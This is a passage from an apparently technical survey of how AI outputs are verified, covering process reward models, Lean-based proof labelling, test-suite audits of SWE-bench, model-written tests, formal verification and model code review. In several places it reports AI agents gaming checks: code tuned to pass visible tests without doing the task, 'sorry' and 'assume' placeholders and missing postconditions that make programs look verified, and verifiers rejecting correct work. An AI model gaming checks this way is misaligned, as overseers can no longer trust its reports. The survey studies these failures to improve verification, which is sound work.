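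The generator's own errors accumulate in the same way. *Hard2Verify* collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and human experts spent over 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Process reward models did badly on these proofs. One of the strongest, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 for the same task on these proofs. Its published step-level scores imply that it passed about 90% of the correct steps but flagged only about 22% of the wrong ones. Many of the weaker judge models also approved nearly everything. GPT-5, the best verifier in the study, had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on steps and 89.7% on whole solutions. Balanced accuracy is the average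 of the share of correct items passed and the share of incorrect items flagged, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 did slightly better on whole solutions because a bad solution usually has several wrong steps, and flagging any one is enough.

Finding where an argument first goes wrong is harder than judging its steps one by one. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) planted an error in a chain of logical deductions and recalculated the later steps so that they followed from it. On 100 such chains, GPT-5 classified 87% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 58% of cases. Gemini 3.1 scored 94% and 83%. Finding the first error matters if a person or a model has to use the verifier's report to repair the work.

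### Where step labels come from

A process reward model needs thousands of examples of good and bad steps. Developers first got these by paying people to label steps. PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels on steps in short mathematics solutions, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

Solutions to harder mathematics problems are harder for people to label. Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level expertise, who reported hesitating when they had no reference solutions, so the researchers gave them these. Up to five experts labelled each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% because no three experts agreed.

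A cheaper way to label steps needs only the known final answer. Suppose a model has written three steps of a loan calculation. A program has a model finish the calculation eight times from that point. If six of the attempts reach the known answer, the third step gets a label of 0.75, the share that succeeded. Math-Shepherd, an open process reward model, was trained on labels of this kind.

However, the label measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, which *Hard2Verify* points out is different from whether the step is correct. A wrong day count can get a high label because a capable model may notice the error and recover from it, and a correct step can get a low label because the rest of the problem is hard. The method also can't be used for proofs, since they have no final answer to compare. On ProcessBench, the existing process reward models, including Math-Shepherd, did worse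 than a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use no continuations in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*. Their labels start at 0.5 and move in a straight line to 1 if the final answer is right, or to 0 if it is wrong. Halfway through a correct solution, for example, the label is 0.75. These labels are enough to train a useful estimate of whether a solution will succeed, but they don't show which step is wrong.

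### Using Lean to label ordinary proofs

A formal checker is a third source of labels. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (*LeanPRM*, 2026) use the proof checker Lean to label proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, then train a verifier that reads only the prose.

The researchers began with about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean. For each one, a model (usually Claude Sonnet 5) wrote a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence of prose and the Lean command that carries it out. The model wrote each proof in one pass without seeing Lean's response, because otherwise it would have repaired the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect.

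Lean then checked the commands in order. The steps before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failing step and everything after it got the label "incorrect". A command can fail because of a slip in the Lean code even when the mathematics is right, so a second model used the error message to classify the failure as an error in the code or in the mathematics. If the error was in the code, the model had one attempt to fix it. If the whole proof passed, this model checked that the prose and the Lean code stated the same mathematics.

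To check the labels, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to judge a sample of proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In a second audit, Opus judged 30 flagged steps from each of several types of error. For errors in how the model had used Lean, such as applying a rewrite in the wrong direction, it judged 77 to 93% of the steps sound. The researchers removed all proofs whose first failure was of this kind, which had made up more than a third of those labelled incorrect.

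That left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, and 4,264 of them contained an error. The labels are still noisy. In each of the two most common remaining error types, Opus judged 13 of 30 flagged steps (43%) to be sound. Opus is only one judge and may have missed real errors, but the researchers also think that most of these steps were correct and that Lean rejected them for formal reasons.

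They used the data to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to label every step and give an overall verdict. Its reward for each attempt was:

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof with an error, the step score is the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof without errors, the step score is 1 if the model labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

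Suppose a proof has six steps and the last two are wrong. A model that flags only step 6 labels all the correct steps and half of the incorrect ones correctly, so its step score is 1 × 0.5 and its reward is 0.35 + 0.3 for the correct verdict, or 0.65. A model that marks every step as correct and approves the proof gets a reward of 0, and one that marks every step as wrong and rejects the proof gets a step score of 0 and only the 0.3 for the verdict. Multiplying the two shares removes most of the benefit of giving every step the same label. Malformed answers and verdicts that contradict the step labels also get a reward of 0.

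The researchers set aside 200 proofs as a test called LeanPRM-Bench, and counted a proof as right only if the model labelled every step correctly. Their training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same amount of training on PRM800K raised it to 60.3%, and training the model to solve mathematics problems instead left it at 48.3%. The table adds three outside benchmarks and four recent commercial models, which received the same instructions but no special training.

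| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
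| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 |

The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench columns show balanced accuracy in judging whole solutions. IMO-GradingBench contains about 1,000 human-graded attempts at 30 olympiad-level problems, and here a verifier had to decide whether each attempt was fully correct. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions with accuracy at accepting correct ones.

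On the outside benchmarks, the commercial models are clearly ahead of the small trained model, by 14 to 19 points on IMO-GradingBench. The small model looks level with them on LeanPRM-Bench, but that test comes from the same process as its training data, so a model can score higher by learning the process's quirks. For example, if an argument stops before its conclusion, the process labels its last step wrong even if that step is true. All four commercial models disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 proofs, and some of those disagreements may reflect the labelling rules rather than bad judgement.

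Training on LeanPRM hardly changed the ProcessBench score, whereas training on PRM800K raised it by almost nine points. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this is because LeanPRM and ProcessBench follow different conventions. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. Some of the gain on Hard2Verify may come from better formatting, because replies that a program can't read count as wrong. This is also how the untrained model could score 37.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

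The trained verifier was also only slightly better than chance at choosing among proofs. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The method still suits a company that wants a cheap verifier it can run itself, but on this evidence, prompting a strong commercial model is better where accuracy matters most.

### Judges that reason and run code

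The models in that table write out their reasoning before they label the steps, but a model that does this can still miscount or multiply wrongly. Running a program can prevent these errors. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a poem that has to be at least 350 words long. A judge that only reads the poem estimates 392 words and passes it, while one that runs a line of Python finds 321.

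Their system, TIR-Judge, can write Python code, read the result and continue reasoning, with up to three runs per case. During training, it received a reward of 1 for a correct judgement if its code and formatting were also in order, 0.1 if the judgement was correct but something else was wrong, and 0 if the judgement was incorrect. For chat and safety questions, it could receive the full reward only if it didn't run code, which taught it not to run code where it wouldn't help.

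Letting Qwen3-8B run code, without extra training, barely changed how often it picked the better of two responses on a set of tasks with checkable answers (65.5% without code, 65.7% with it). When it had to score each response separately, running code reduced its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. After training, the version that learned without examples from a stronger model reached 75.7% on pairs, and 94.0% on the mathematics problems among them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained about three points on pairs from running code without any extra training, so today's best models may not need the training. These gains are for comparing two responses, but a company usually has one response and needs to know whether it is right.

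*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks each solution in two directions. A forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the previous ones. A backward pass starts from the answer and checks whether it meets every condition in the problem, which can catch a neat solution that ignores one of them. In both passes, the model makes a plan, checks the steps one at a time and can run Python. In one example, a solution gives the number of ways to choose 3 items from 34 as 5,884. An ordinary judge accepts this, but calculating it in Python gives 5,984.

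The researchers tested the verifier by having it choose among 128 candidate solutions to each problem. On a set of 500 competition problems, a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier chose a correct solution 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning model and 70.2% for the best process reward model tested. That process reward model did better on primary-school problems, with 95.4% against the trained verifier's 93.3%. The two-way check used 8,349 tokens per case, compared with 2,560 for the base model, and took almost three times as long. Most of the extra computation comes from making two passes, and either pass alone was already competitive. The method did much better than the base model even without code, which suggests that the structure of the check matters as well as the code.

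### Translating the whole argument into Lean

Lean can also serve as the verifier itself. A person or a model writes the claim as a formal statement and the argument as a formal proof, and Lean checks that every step follows from its axioms and definitions. A proof that passes guarantees the formal statement, however long the argument is, because Lean doesn't have the 2% error rate per step that made the 20-step argument so hard to pass. The same approach can prove properties of programs, which the next section covers.

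The guarantee holds only if the proof is complete. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that work on the rest can continue. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found a proof containing "sorry" among those they had labelled correct. A verifier has to reject any proof that contains a placeholder or relies on another result that does. It also has to reject unapproved axioms, since an author can add the desired conclusion as an axiom.

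A failed proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The *LeanPRM* audits show that Lean often rejects a formal step even though the mathematics behind it is sound. Like a rule-based matcher, Lean rejects a lot of correct work but almost never passes incorrect work, so a company could treat a pass as settled and send failures to another verifier or a person.

The larger risk, as with the refunds in two currencies, is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that refinancing never costs a customer money. She defines the saving as the old cost minus the new cost, and stores both in cents as natural numbers, Lean's type for whole numbers from zero upwards. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that the saving is never negative for any two loans, even if the new one costs more.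 Contradictory assumptions are just as dangerous, because any statement can be proved from them.

Ordinary tests catch many of these mistakes. If the old loan costs €900 and the new one €1,000, the formal definition should give a saving of −€100, but here it gives 0. Proving that at least one realistic case satisfies all the assumptions also helps, as does having someone who hasn't seen the original claim explain the formal statement in plain words. LeanPRM uses a model to compare the prose with the formal proof, but then the process again relies on a model that can make mistakes. The comparison is still less work than checking the whole argument, and the company has to do it only once for a formula it will use on thousands of loans.

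### What carries over to company calculations

None of these studies tested verifiers on invoices, loan agreements or spreadsheets. The closest material is the exam-style questions on engineering in *PRIME* and on economics in *General-Reasoner*. Exam questions usually supply all the facts needed, whereas a company's calculation takes its facts from contracts and databases. The calculation can therefore go wrong before the first step, for example if the model reads last year's interest rate.

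The findings about answer matching should carry over best. A company with confirmed figures for past loans can compare a new model's answers with them, but it will have the same trouble with formats. It should specify the currency, unit and permitted rounding, so that "€1,033.33" and "1033.33 EUR" match but "€1,033" matches only if rounding to whole euros is acceptable. Errors would compound across steps here too. A verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps would flag 17% of sound nine-step loan calculations if its errors were independent.

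There is less reason to expect the trained verifiers to work as well on other kinds of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B lost more than half its score when it moved from one kind of mathematics to another, and xVerify's accuracy differed by 13 points between chemistry and mathematics. Scores for process reward models and for LeanPRM are therefore weak evidence of how well they would check a refinancing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list work outside mathematics as a future step.

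Running code is safer, because multiplication works the same way in a loan calculation as in an olympiad problem. The company can also require the generator to write the calculation as a short program with named inputs. A verifier can then compare each input with the company's records and run the program again, so a judge model only has to assess the method.

A calculation can be exact and still wrong if it uses the wrong method. Interest on €200,000 at 6% a year for 31 days is €1,033.33 if the contract counts 360 days to the year and €1,019.18 if it counts 365. Python will compute either figure correctly, and Lean will prove either one from the corresponding definitions. To tell which is right, the verifier needs the contract clause that sets the day count.

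## Checking code by running tests or proving properties

A verifier can run tests on code or check a formal proof about it instead of relying on reading the code. With either method, the verdict is reliable only to the extent that the tests or proof cover what the company wants the code to do.

### How a test suite reaches a verdict

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, is a typical example of checking code by running tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task has two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether a change solves the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check whether a change breaks something else. The agent can't see either group, and its change counts as correct only if every test passes.

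Suppose a billing system has a function that converts a price into the number that the payment provider expects, which is cents for euros but whole yen for yen. The current version multiplies everything by 100:

```python
def charge_amount(amount, currency):
    return round(amount * 100)
```

According to a bug report, customers pay 100 times too much in currencies without cents, such as the yen. The company has two tests for the fix.

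| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| `charge_amount(500, "JPY") == 500` | Fails | Must pass |
| `charge_amount(12.50, "EUR") == 1250` | Passes | Must still pass |

One agent adds a line that leaves the amount unchanged if the currency is "JPY". Both tests pass, but customers who use Korean won, another currency without cents, still pay 100 times too much. The tests miss this error because neither one covers the won.

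Another agent handles every currency correctly by looking up its number of decimal places in a table. But suppose the tests also import `decimal_places`, a helper function from the developer's original fix. The bug report doesn't mention that name and the agent's program doesn't use it, so the import fails and the tests reject a correct program.

### What audits of benchmark tests found

In a similar case, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as an example of a test that is too narrow because it enforces one particular implementation. Other tests are too wide because they check for things the task description doesn't ask for. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests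 covered all three problems that the developers' change had fixed, but the description mentioned only one.

The audit covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI had selected in 2024 to avoid these faults. In that selection, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of three reviewers found a serious problem. In 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks from the set (27.6%). They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% and too wide in 18.8%, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

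OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, which would be 16% of the 500 if all the others were sound. Choosing tasks that a model fails also makes an audit more likely to find tests that are too strict, and less likely to find tests that are too lenient, because those let the model pass.

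OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) judged to be broken. Engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The table shows the four main faults as they might appear in the billing example.

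| Fault | In the billing example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import `decimal_places`, a name the task never gives | False rejection |
| Underspecified task | The tests also cover the Kuwaiti dinar, which has three decimal places, but the task mentions only currencies without cents | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests cover the yen but not the won | False acceptance |
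| Misleading task | The task asks for the amount as text, but the tests expect a number | False rejection |

The mismatch between a task's instructions and its hidden test can be tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two.

The agents and the engineers differed most on low-coverage tests, which the agents identified as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, but by these counts only 66 to 73% are sound, so it must have passed some broken ones. Perhaps their tests were lenient, or the model guessed an unstated requirement or had seen the solution.

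### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Even sound tests check only part of what a software team wants. In the METR study described earlier, maintainers reviewed changes by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automated test scores after METR's adjustment for human-written changes, and 35 points below without it.

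Better tests could catch many of the changes that maintainers rejected for breaking other code or leaving the problem unfixed. Tests can't easily detect code that is too long or ignores the project's conventions, but a model that reviews the code might. GPT-5's code had more of these quality problems than the Claude models' code.

METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The maintainers came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked 31 such changes across 27 tasks and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. That is far fewer overly strict tests than OpenAI found, but METR's check was small and OpenAI had picked tasks that models struggled with.

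### Making a test suite stricter

The simplest improvement is to run more of the tests that already exist. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an audit of 877 changes that had passed the selected tests in SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 of those changes were wrong.

The next step is to add inputs, such as the won, a price of zero or a refund. A coverage tool can help by listing the lines that no test runs. But a test can run a line without checking that its result is correct. For example, a test could call `charge_amount(9000, "KRW")` and pass as long as the function returns any number.

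Differential testing compares the new program with a reference program on the same inputs. It suits a company that is replacing an old billing system, because the old system can supply the expected results. But the old system may have faults too, and the two may be allowed to differ, so a difference is a good reason to review the new code but not enough to reject it. In the audit of 877 changes, 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix on generated inputs, and the developers' tests had missed 215 of these. The auditors examined 77 of the differing changes by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51.

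Mutation testing looks for gaps in the tests by breaking the program on purpose. Someone changes 100 to 10 in the billing function, or removes the yen from the table of currencies, and runs the tests. If the tests still pass, they are missing a check for that error.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods. A model wrote new tests for each task in SWE-bench Verified, then revised any that depended on details of the developers' fix. It added tests for relevant lines that no test had run. A model then wrote variants of the fix that passed the existing tests, and three models voted on whether each variant behaved differently from the fix. If a wrong variant passed the new tests, a model wrote another test to catch it. If an equivalent variant failed, a model loosened the test responsible.

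The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 changes that had passed before (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a database password had to be text, but the original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 changes that would fail if the password was a number. The first round of new tests caught at least one bad change in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that hadn't run raised this to 198, and using the deliberately broken programs raised it to 251.

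Stricter tests can also reject good changes. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to the developers' own solution. They corrected or removed these tests before calculating the results above. They describe the 53 tasks as a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this figure counts tasks with a faulty test, not correct changes that the tests rejected. The study doesn't measure how many of the 2,184 rejected changes were acceptable.

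Hidden tests help because an agent that sees test results will adjust its program until the tests pass. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models repaired code using tests that another model-based system had written. Of the first versions that passed these tests, 22% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the models had used the visible tests to revise their code, these shares rose to 25% and 36%. More programs passed the visible tests after revision, so the increase doesn't show that revising made individual programs worse. It does show that a pass meant slightly less. (Agents can also write code that satisfies tests without doing the task, which a later section covers.)

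All these methods depend on the software that runs the tests and reads the results. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which correcting that software changed the verdict on 79 submissions to SWE-bench Verified without any new tests. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had to drop 35 tasks from another benchmark because its software counted skipped tests as passes. A company can catch such faults by submitting an empty change, which should fail, and a known good one, which should pass.

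### How well models write tests

Companies often have no developer-written tests for a new feature, so a model has to write them from the request. Evaluators usually judge such tests by checking that they fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. The invented tests for the billing function would meet that standard, even though one wrong program passes them.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran model-written tests against many attempts at the same task. They collected 82,579 changes written by coding agents for 619 tasks in ten programming languages, and used each task's official tests to label 27,749 of them correct and 54,830 incorrect. The table shows results for tests from five agents. Youden's J is calculated from the two columns before it, and the last column shows the share of tasks in which the tests reproduced the reported problem and judged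 every change correctly.

| Model that wrote the tests | Incorrect changes rejected | Correct changes accepted | Youden's J | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 0.39 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 0.46 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 0.53 | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 0.51 | 5.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 0.21 | 6.0% |

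Lu and colleagues rank the models by the last column, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol first. But that column requires correct verdicts on over 130 changes per task on average, and a company usually has only a few to check, so the middle columns are more useful to it. If 50 of an agent's 100 changes are correct, tests by GPT-5.6 Sol would pass about 25 of them and at most 6 of the 50 incorrect ones. Tests by Claude Opus 5 would pass about 33 correct changes and at most 7 incorrect ones. The share of passed changes that are correct is about the same for both, at just over 80%, but the company keeps about a third more of the correct changes with Claude Opus 5.

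The true error rates may be somewhat lower than the table implies, because a test run that crashed or gave no clear result counted as neither an acceptance nor a rejection. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks on which most models' tests easily reproduced the problem, so the remaining tasks are harder than average. The labels come from official tests, which can also be wrong, although a model and human reviewers first screened out tasks with visibly poor tests.

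In one task, both errors occurred in the same test suite. The web server Caddy failed to start if its settings listed several default network addresses. A test written by GPT-5.6 Sol correctly failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. But it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a change that they reject. It also required an error message for an empty list, so it rejected a change that the official tests accept. The bug report mentions neither the order nor the error message.

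Yin and colleagues found the same tendency to reject too much. They asked 19 models to write programs that check other agents' work, including code changes for 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, the programs accepted only 40.2% of valid changes on average. Some rejected working fixes without running them because the fixes weren't in a particular place or didn't contain particular text. The study also covered tasks involving tool calls and business records. Across all task types, 88 to 96% of the false rejections they analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to a task.

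That pattern makes many of these failures easy to detect. If a suite rejects every attempt by several capable agents, a fault in the suite is a likely cause, and someone should read it before the agents try again. Yin and colleagues found that models often submitted a check without confirming that any correct solution passed it. They recommend trying one correct solution, then others that differ in ways the task allows.

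A test writer can also pick up a mistake from the task description. In experiments reported in *Verification Trap* (2026), models wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists when they were falsely told that a function's input was always sorted. A model that reads "all our currencies have two decimal places" will probably not test the yen, which has none. The test writer should therefore work from the original bug report and the company's records, not from the coding agent's summary of them.

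### Proving that a program meets a specification

Formal verification replaces the list of test cases with a general statement about what the program must do. The statement, called the specification, has preconditions, which say what inputs the program may receive, and postconditions, which say what must be true of its output. A specification for refunds, with amounts in cents, could look like this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker:

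```dafny
method Refund(paid: int, requested: int) returns (r: int)
  requires 0 <= paid && 0 <= requested
  ensures 0 <= r <= paid
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` line states that the refund is never negative and never more than the customer paid. A person or model then writes the program and enough of a proof for the checker to confirm that every permitted input leads to a permitted output. If the program has a loop, the proof usually needs an invariant, a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats.

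Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust code, pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the author adds only the hints the solver needs. Lean requires a complete proof, but the author can generate parts of it automatically, and anyone can recheck the finished proof later.

Writing these proofs was very hard for models until recently. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust with specifications, programs and proofs. In May 2026, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from a plain description 97.5% of the time, but when given both the program and its specification, it wrote a valid Verus proof only 13.8% of the time. It had one attempt at each task and couldn't see the checker's output.

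By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had proofs for the whole set, which they report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Opus could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean freely between submissions, but Lean accepted 71% of the proofs on the first submission. Given up to ten attempts, Opus also worked in Verus and proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proved the 50 theorems that had taken Opus the longest.

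Much of the improvement comes from the checker's feedback. On VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, general models without feedback proved 10.6 to 19.6% of the tasks even with 128 attempts at each, according to *Eureka* (2026). Systems that used Lean's error messages to revise their proofs all proved at least 84.7%. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% success on DafnyBench, a set of 782 verification tasks.

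Larger programs are harder to verify, because a proof about one function may depend on facts about many others. *KVerus* (2026), a system that looks up those facts before writing a Verus proof, succeeded on 51.0% of tasks from whole code repositories and verified 23 functions in a real memory-management system. Its results predate Claude Opus 5.5, so current models may well do better. Serbanuta and colleagues have used their tool on production code since June 2026, but they don't yet know how far their benchmark results will carry over to code without written specifications.

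### When the specification is too weak

The refund specification above has a serious gap. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, because zero is neither negative nor more than the customer paid. Dafny would accept the program, and no customer would ever get a refund. Adding one line closes the gap:

```dafny
  ensures r == if requested <= paid then requested else paid
```

Trying an example reveals the mistake, as with the formal definition of the loan saving. The customer paid 8,000 cents for the €80 headphones and requested 8,000 back, so a refund of 0 is wrong, but only the second specification rejects it.

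Xie and colleagues turned 85% of their postconditions into runnable programs, fed them wrong outputs and found that 60 accepted at least one. In one problem, the program had to return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 twice if the number wasn't there. The specification accepted −9 and −8. A specification can also be too strict. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) describes a model-written postcondition that rejects −2, a correct output for the list −5, −2, −10.

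Some programs pass a formal checker with almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Python programs by way of Dafny, following an earlier published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked basic properties, such as that they finish, but not whether their results were right. It would therefore be accurate but very misleading to report that 99.1% of the programs were "verified".

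Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to a separately written specification. Of the programs it fully verified, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. These failures could come from weak specifications, the translation into Rust, or faults in the tests. Checking that a specification exists takes milliseconds, so it is worth doing, but it doesn't replace trying the specification on examples.

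The `assume` statement in Verus is the counterpart of Lean's `sorry`. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such statements had concealed weak specifications in programs that Verus reported as verified. Xie and colleagues ran Verus with an option that forbids these shortcuts, and a company should do the same.

Models are worse at writing specifications than at writing code. GPT-5.5 wrote an adequate specification on its first attempt for 57.2% of the VeriContest problems. Experts also make mistakes in specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI agents to examine the 161 human-written Lean specifications in the CLEVER benchmark and found arguable errors in 80. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Against the sound specifications, the best agent proved 92.3% of its programs correct. Proof writing is therefore no longer the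 main obstacle on small programs, and a company's experts can spend their time on the specification.

Most specifications also don't cover speed. *P³* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy a specification with a program whose running time grows exponentially. In *AxDafny*, the system verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, but only 6 of these programs passed the contest's tests. Of the rest, 44 ran too slowly and 2 used too much memory. A company should therefore also run ordinary tests on proven programs, with limits on time and memory.

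## Checking code by having a model review it

A model that reviews code needs only the request and the program, so a company can use one when it has no tests or wants to look for faults that its tests miss. In the billing example, the model could use the fact that the Korean won has no cents to detect the error that both tests missed.

The company has to decide what input to give the reviewing model, whether to let it run the code, and whether it should return only a verdict or also an explanation and a fix.

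### One program or two, and how much context

A model reviewing code can judge a single program or pick the better of two, and picking is usually easier. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. In each pair, one module met the specification and the other had a bug. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the modules separately, it was right about both in 94% of pairs. When it saw them side by side, it picked the correct one in 98% of pairs, whichever came first. Side-by-side review helps only if a company has two programs to compare, and both may be wrong.

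The reviewer also needs enough context. For *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 80 engineers verified review comments on 200 changes to open-source software, leaving 1,505 valid comments. Half of them (754) required only the changed lines, but 518 required the rest of the file and 233 required information from elsewhere in the project. For example, a reviewer given only `charge_amount` can't detect that another file has already converted the price to cents.

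More context doesn't always lead to better reviews, though. Without extra context, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 42.9% of the known issues, but only 8.7% of its comments matched one. When it worked as an agent that could search the repository, 39.9% of its comments matched a known issue, but it found only 10.1% of the issues because it commented about a twentieth as often. The other four models became equally quiet, with much smaller gains in precision. (The true precision is probably higher in both settings, because a valid comment that isn't on the list counts as wrong.)

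Kumar (2026) instead pasted a fixed selection of context into the prompt. The paper's benchmark, *SWE-PRBench*, has 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before they are added to the main code. When the prompt contained little more than the change itself, eight models found 15 to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when the prompt also described the surrounding code and tests. Kumar suggests that the extra material diluted the models' attention, but the longest prompts had only about 500 more tokens than the shortest, so the choice of material may matter more than its length.

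OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. Together, these studies suggest that letting the reviewer search works better than pasting context into its prompt, but a company should check that its reviewer doesn't simply stop commenting.

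### The dispute over explanations and fixes

If a reviewing model returns only "reject", the developer has to find the fault. An explanation and a proposed fix are more useful, but asking for them might lead the model to report faults that don't exist.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested code review by models on three benchmarks of short Python functions, using a correct and a buggy version of each. Five models reviewed every program with three prompts. One asked only whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

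On the benchmark HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73% when it also had to explain and fix them. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the longest prompt raised the false rejection rate from 41.9% to 60.7% and lowered the false acceptance rate from 11.5% to 7.9%. The most common complaint in the explanations for these false rejections was a general claim of faulty logic (48%), and another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task.

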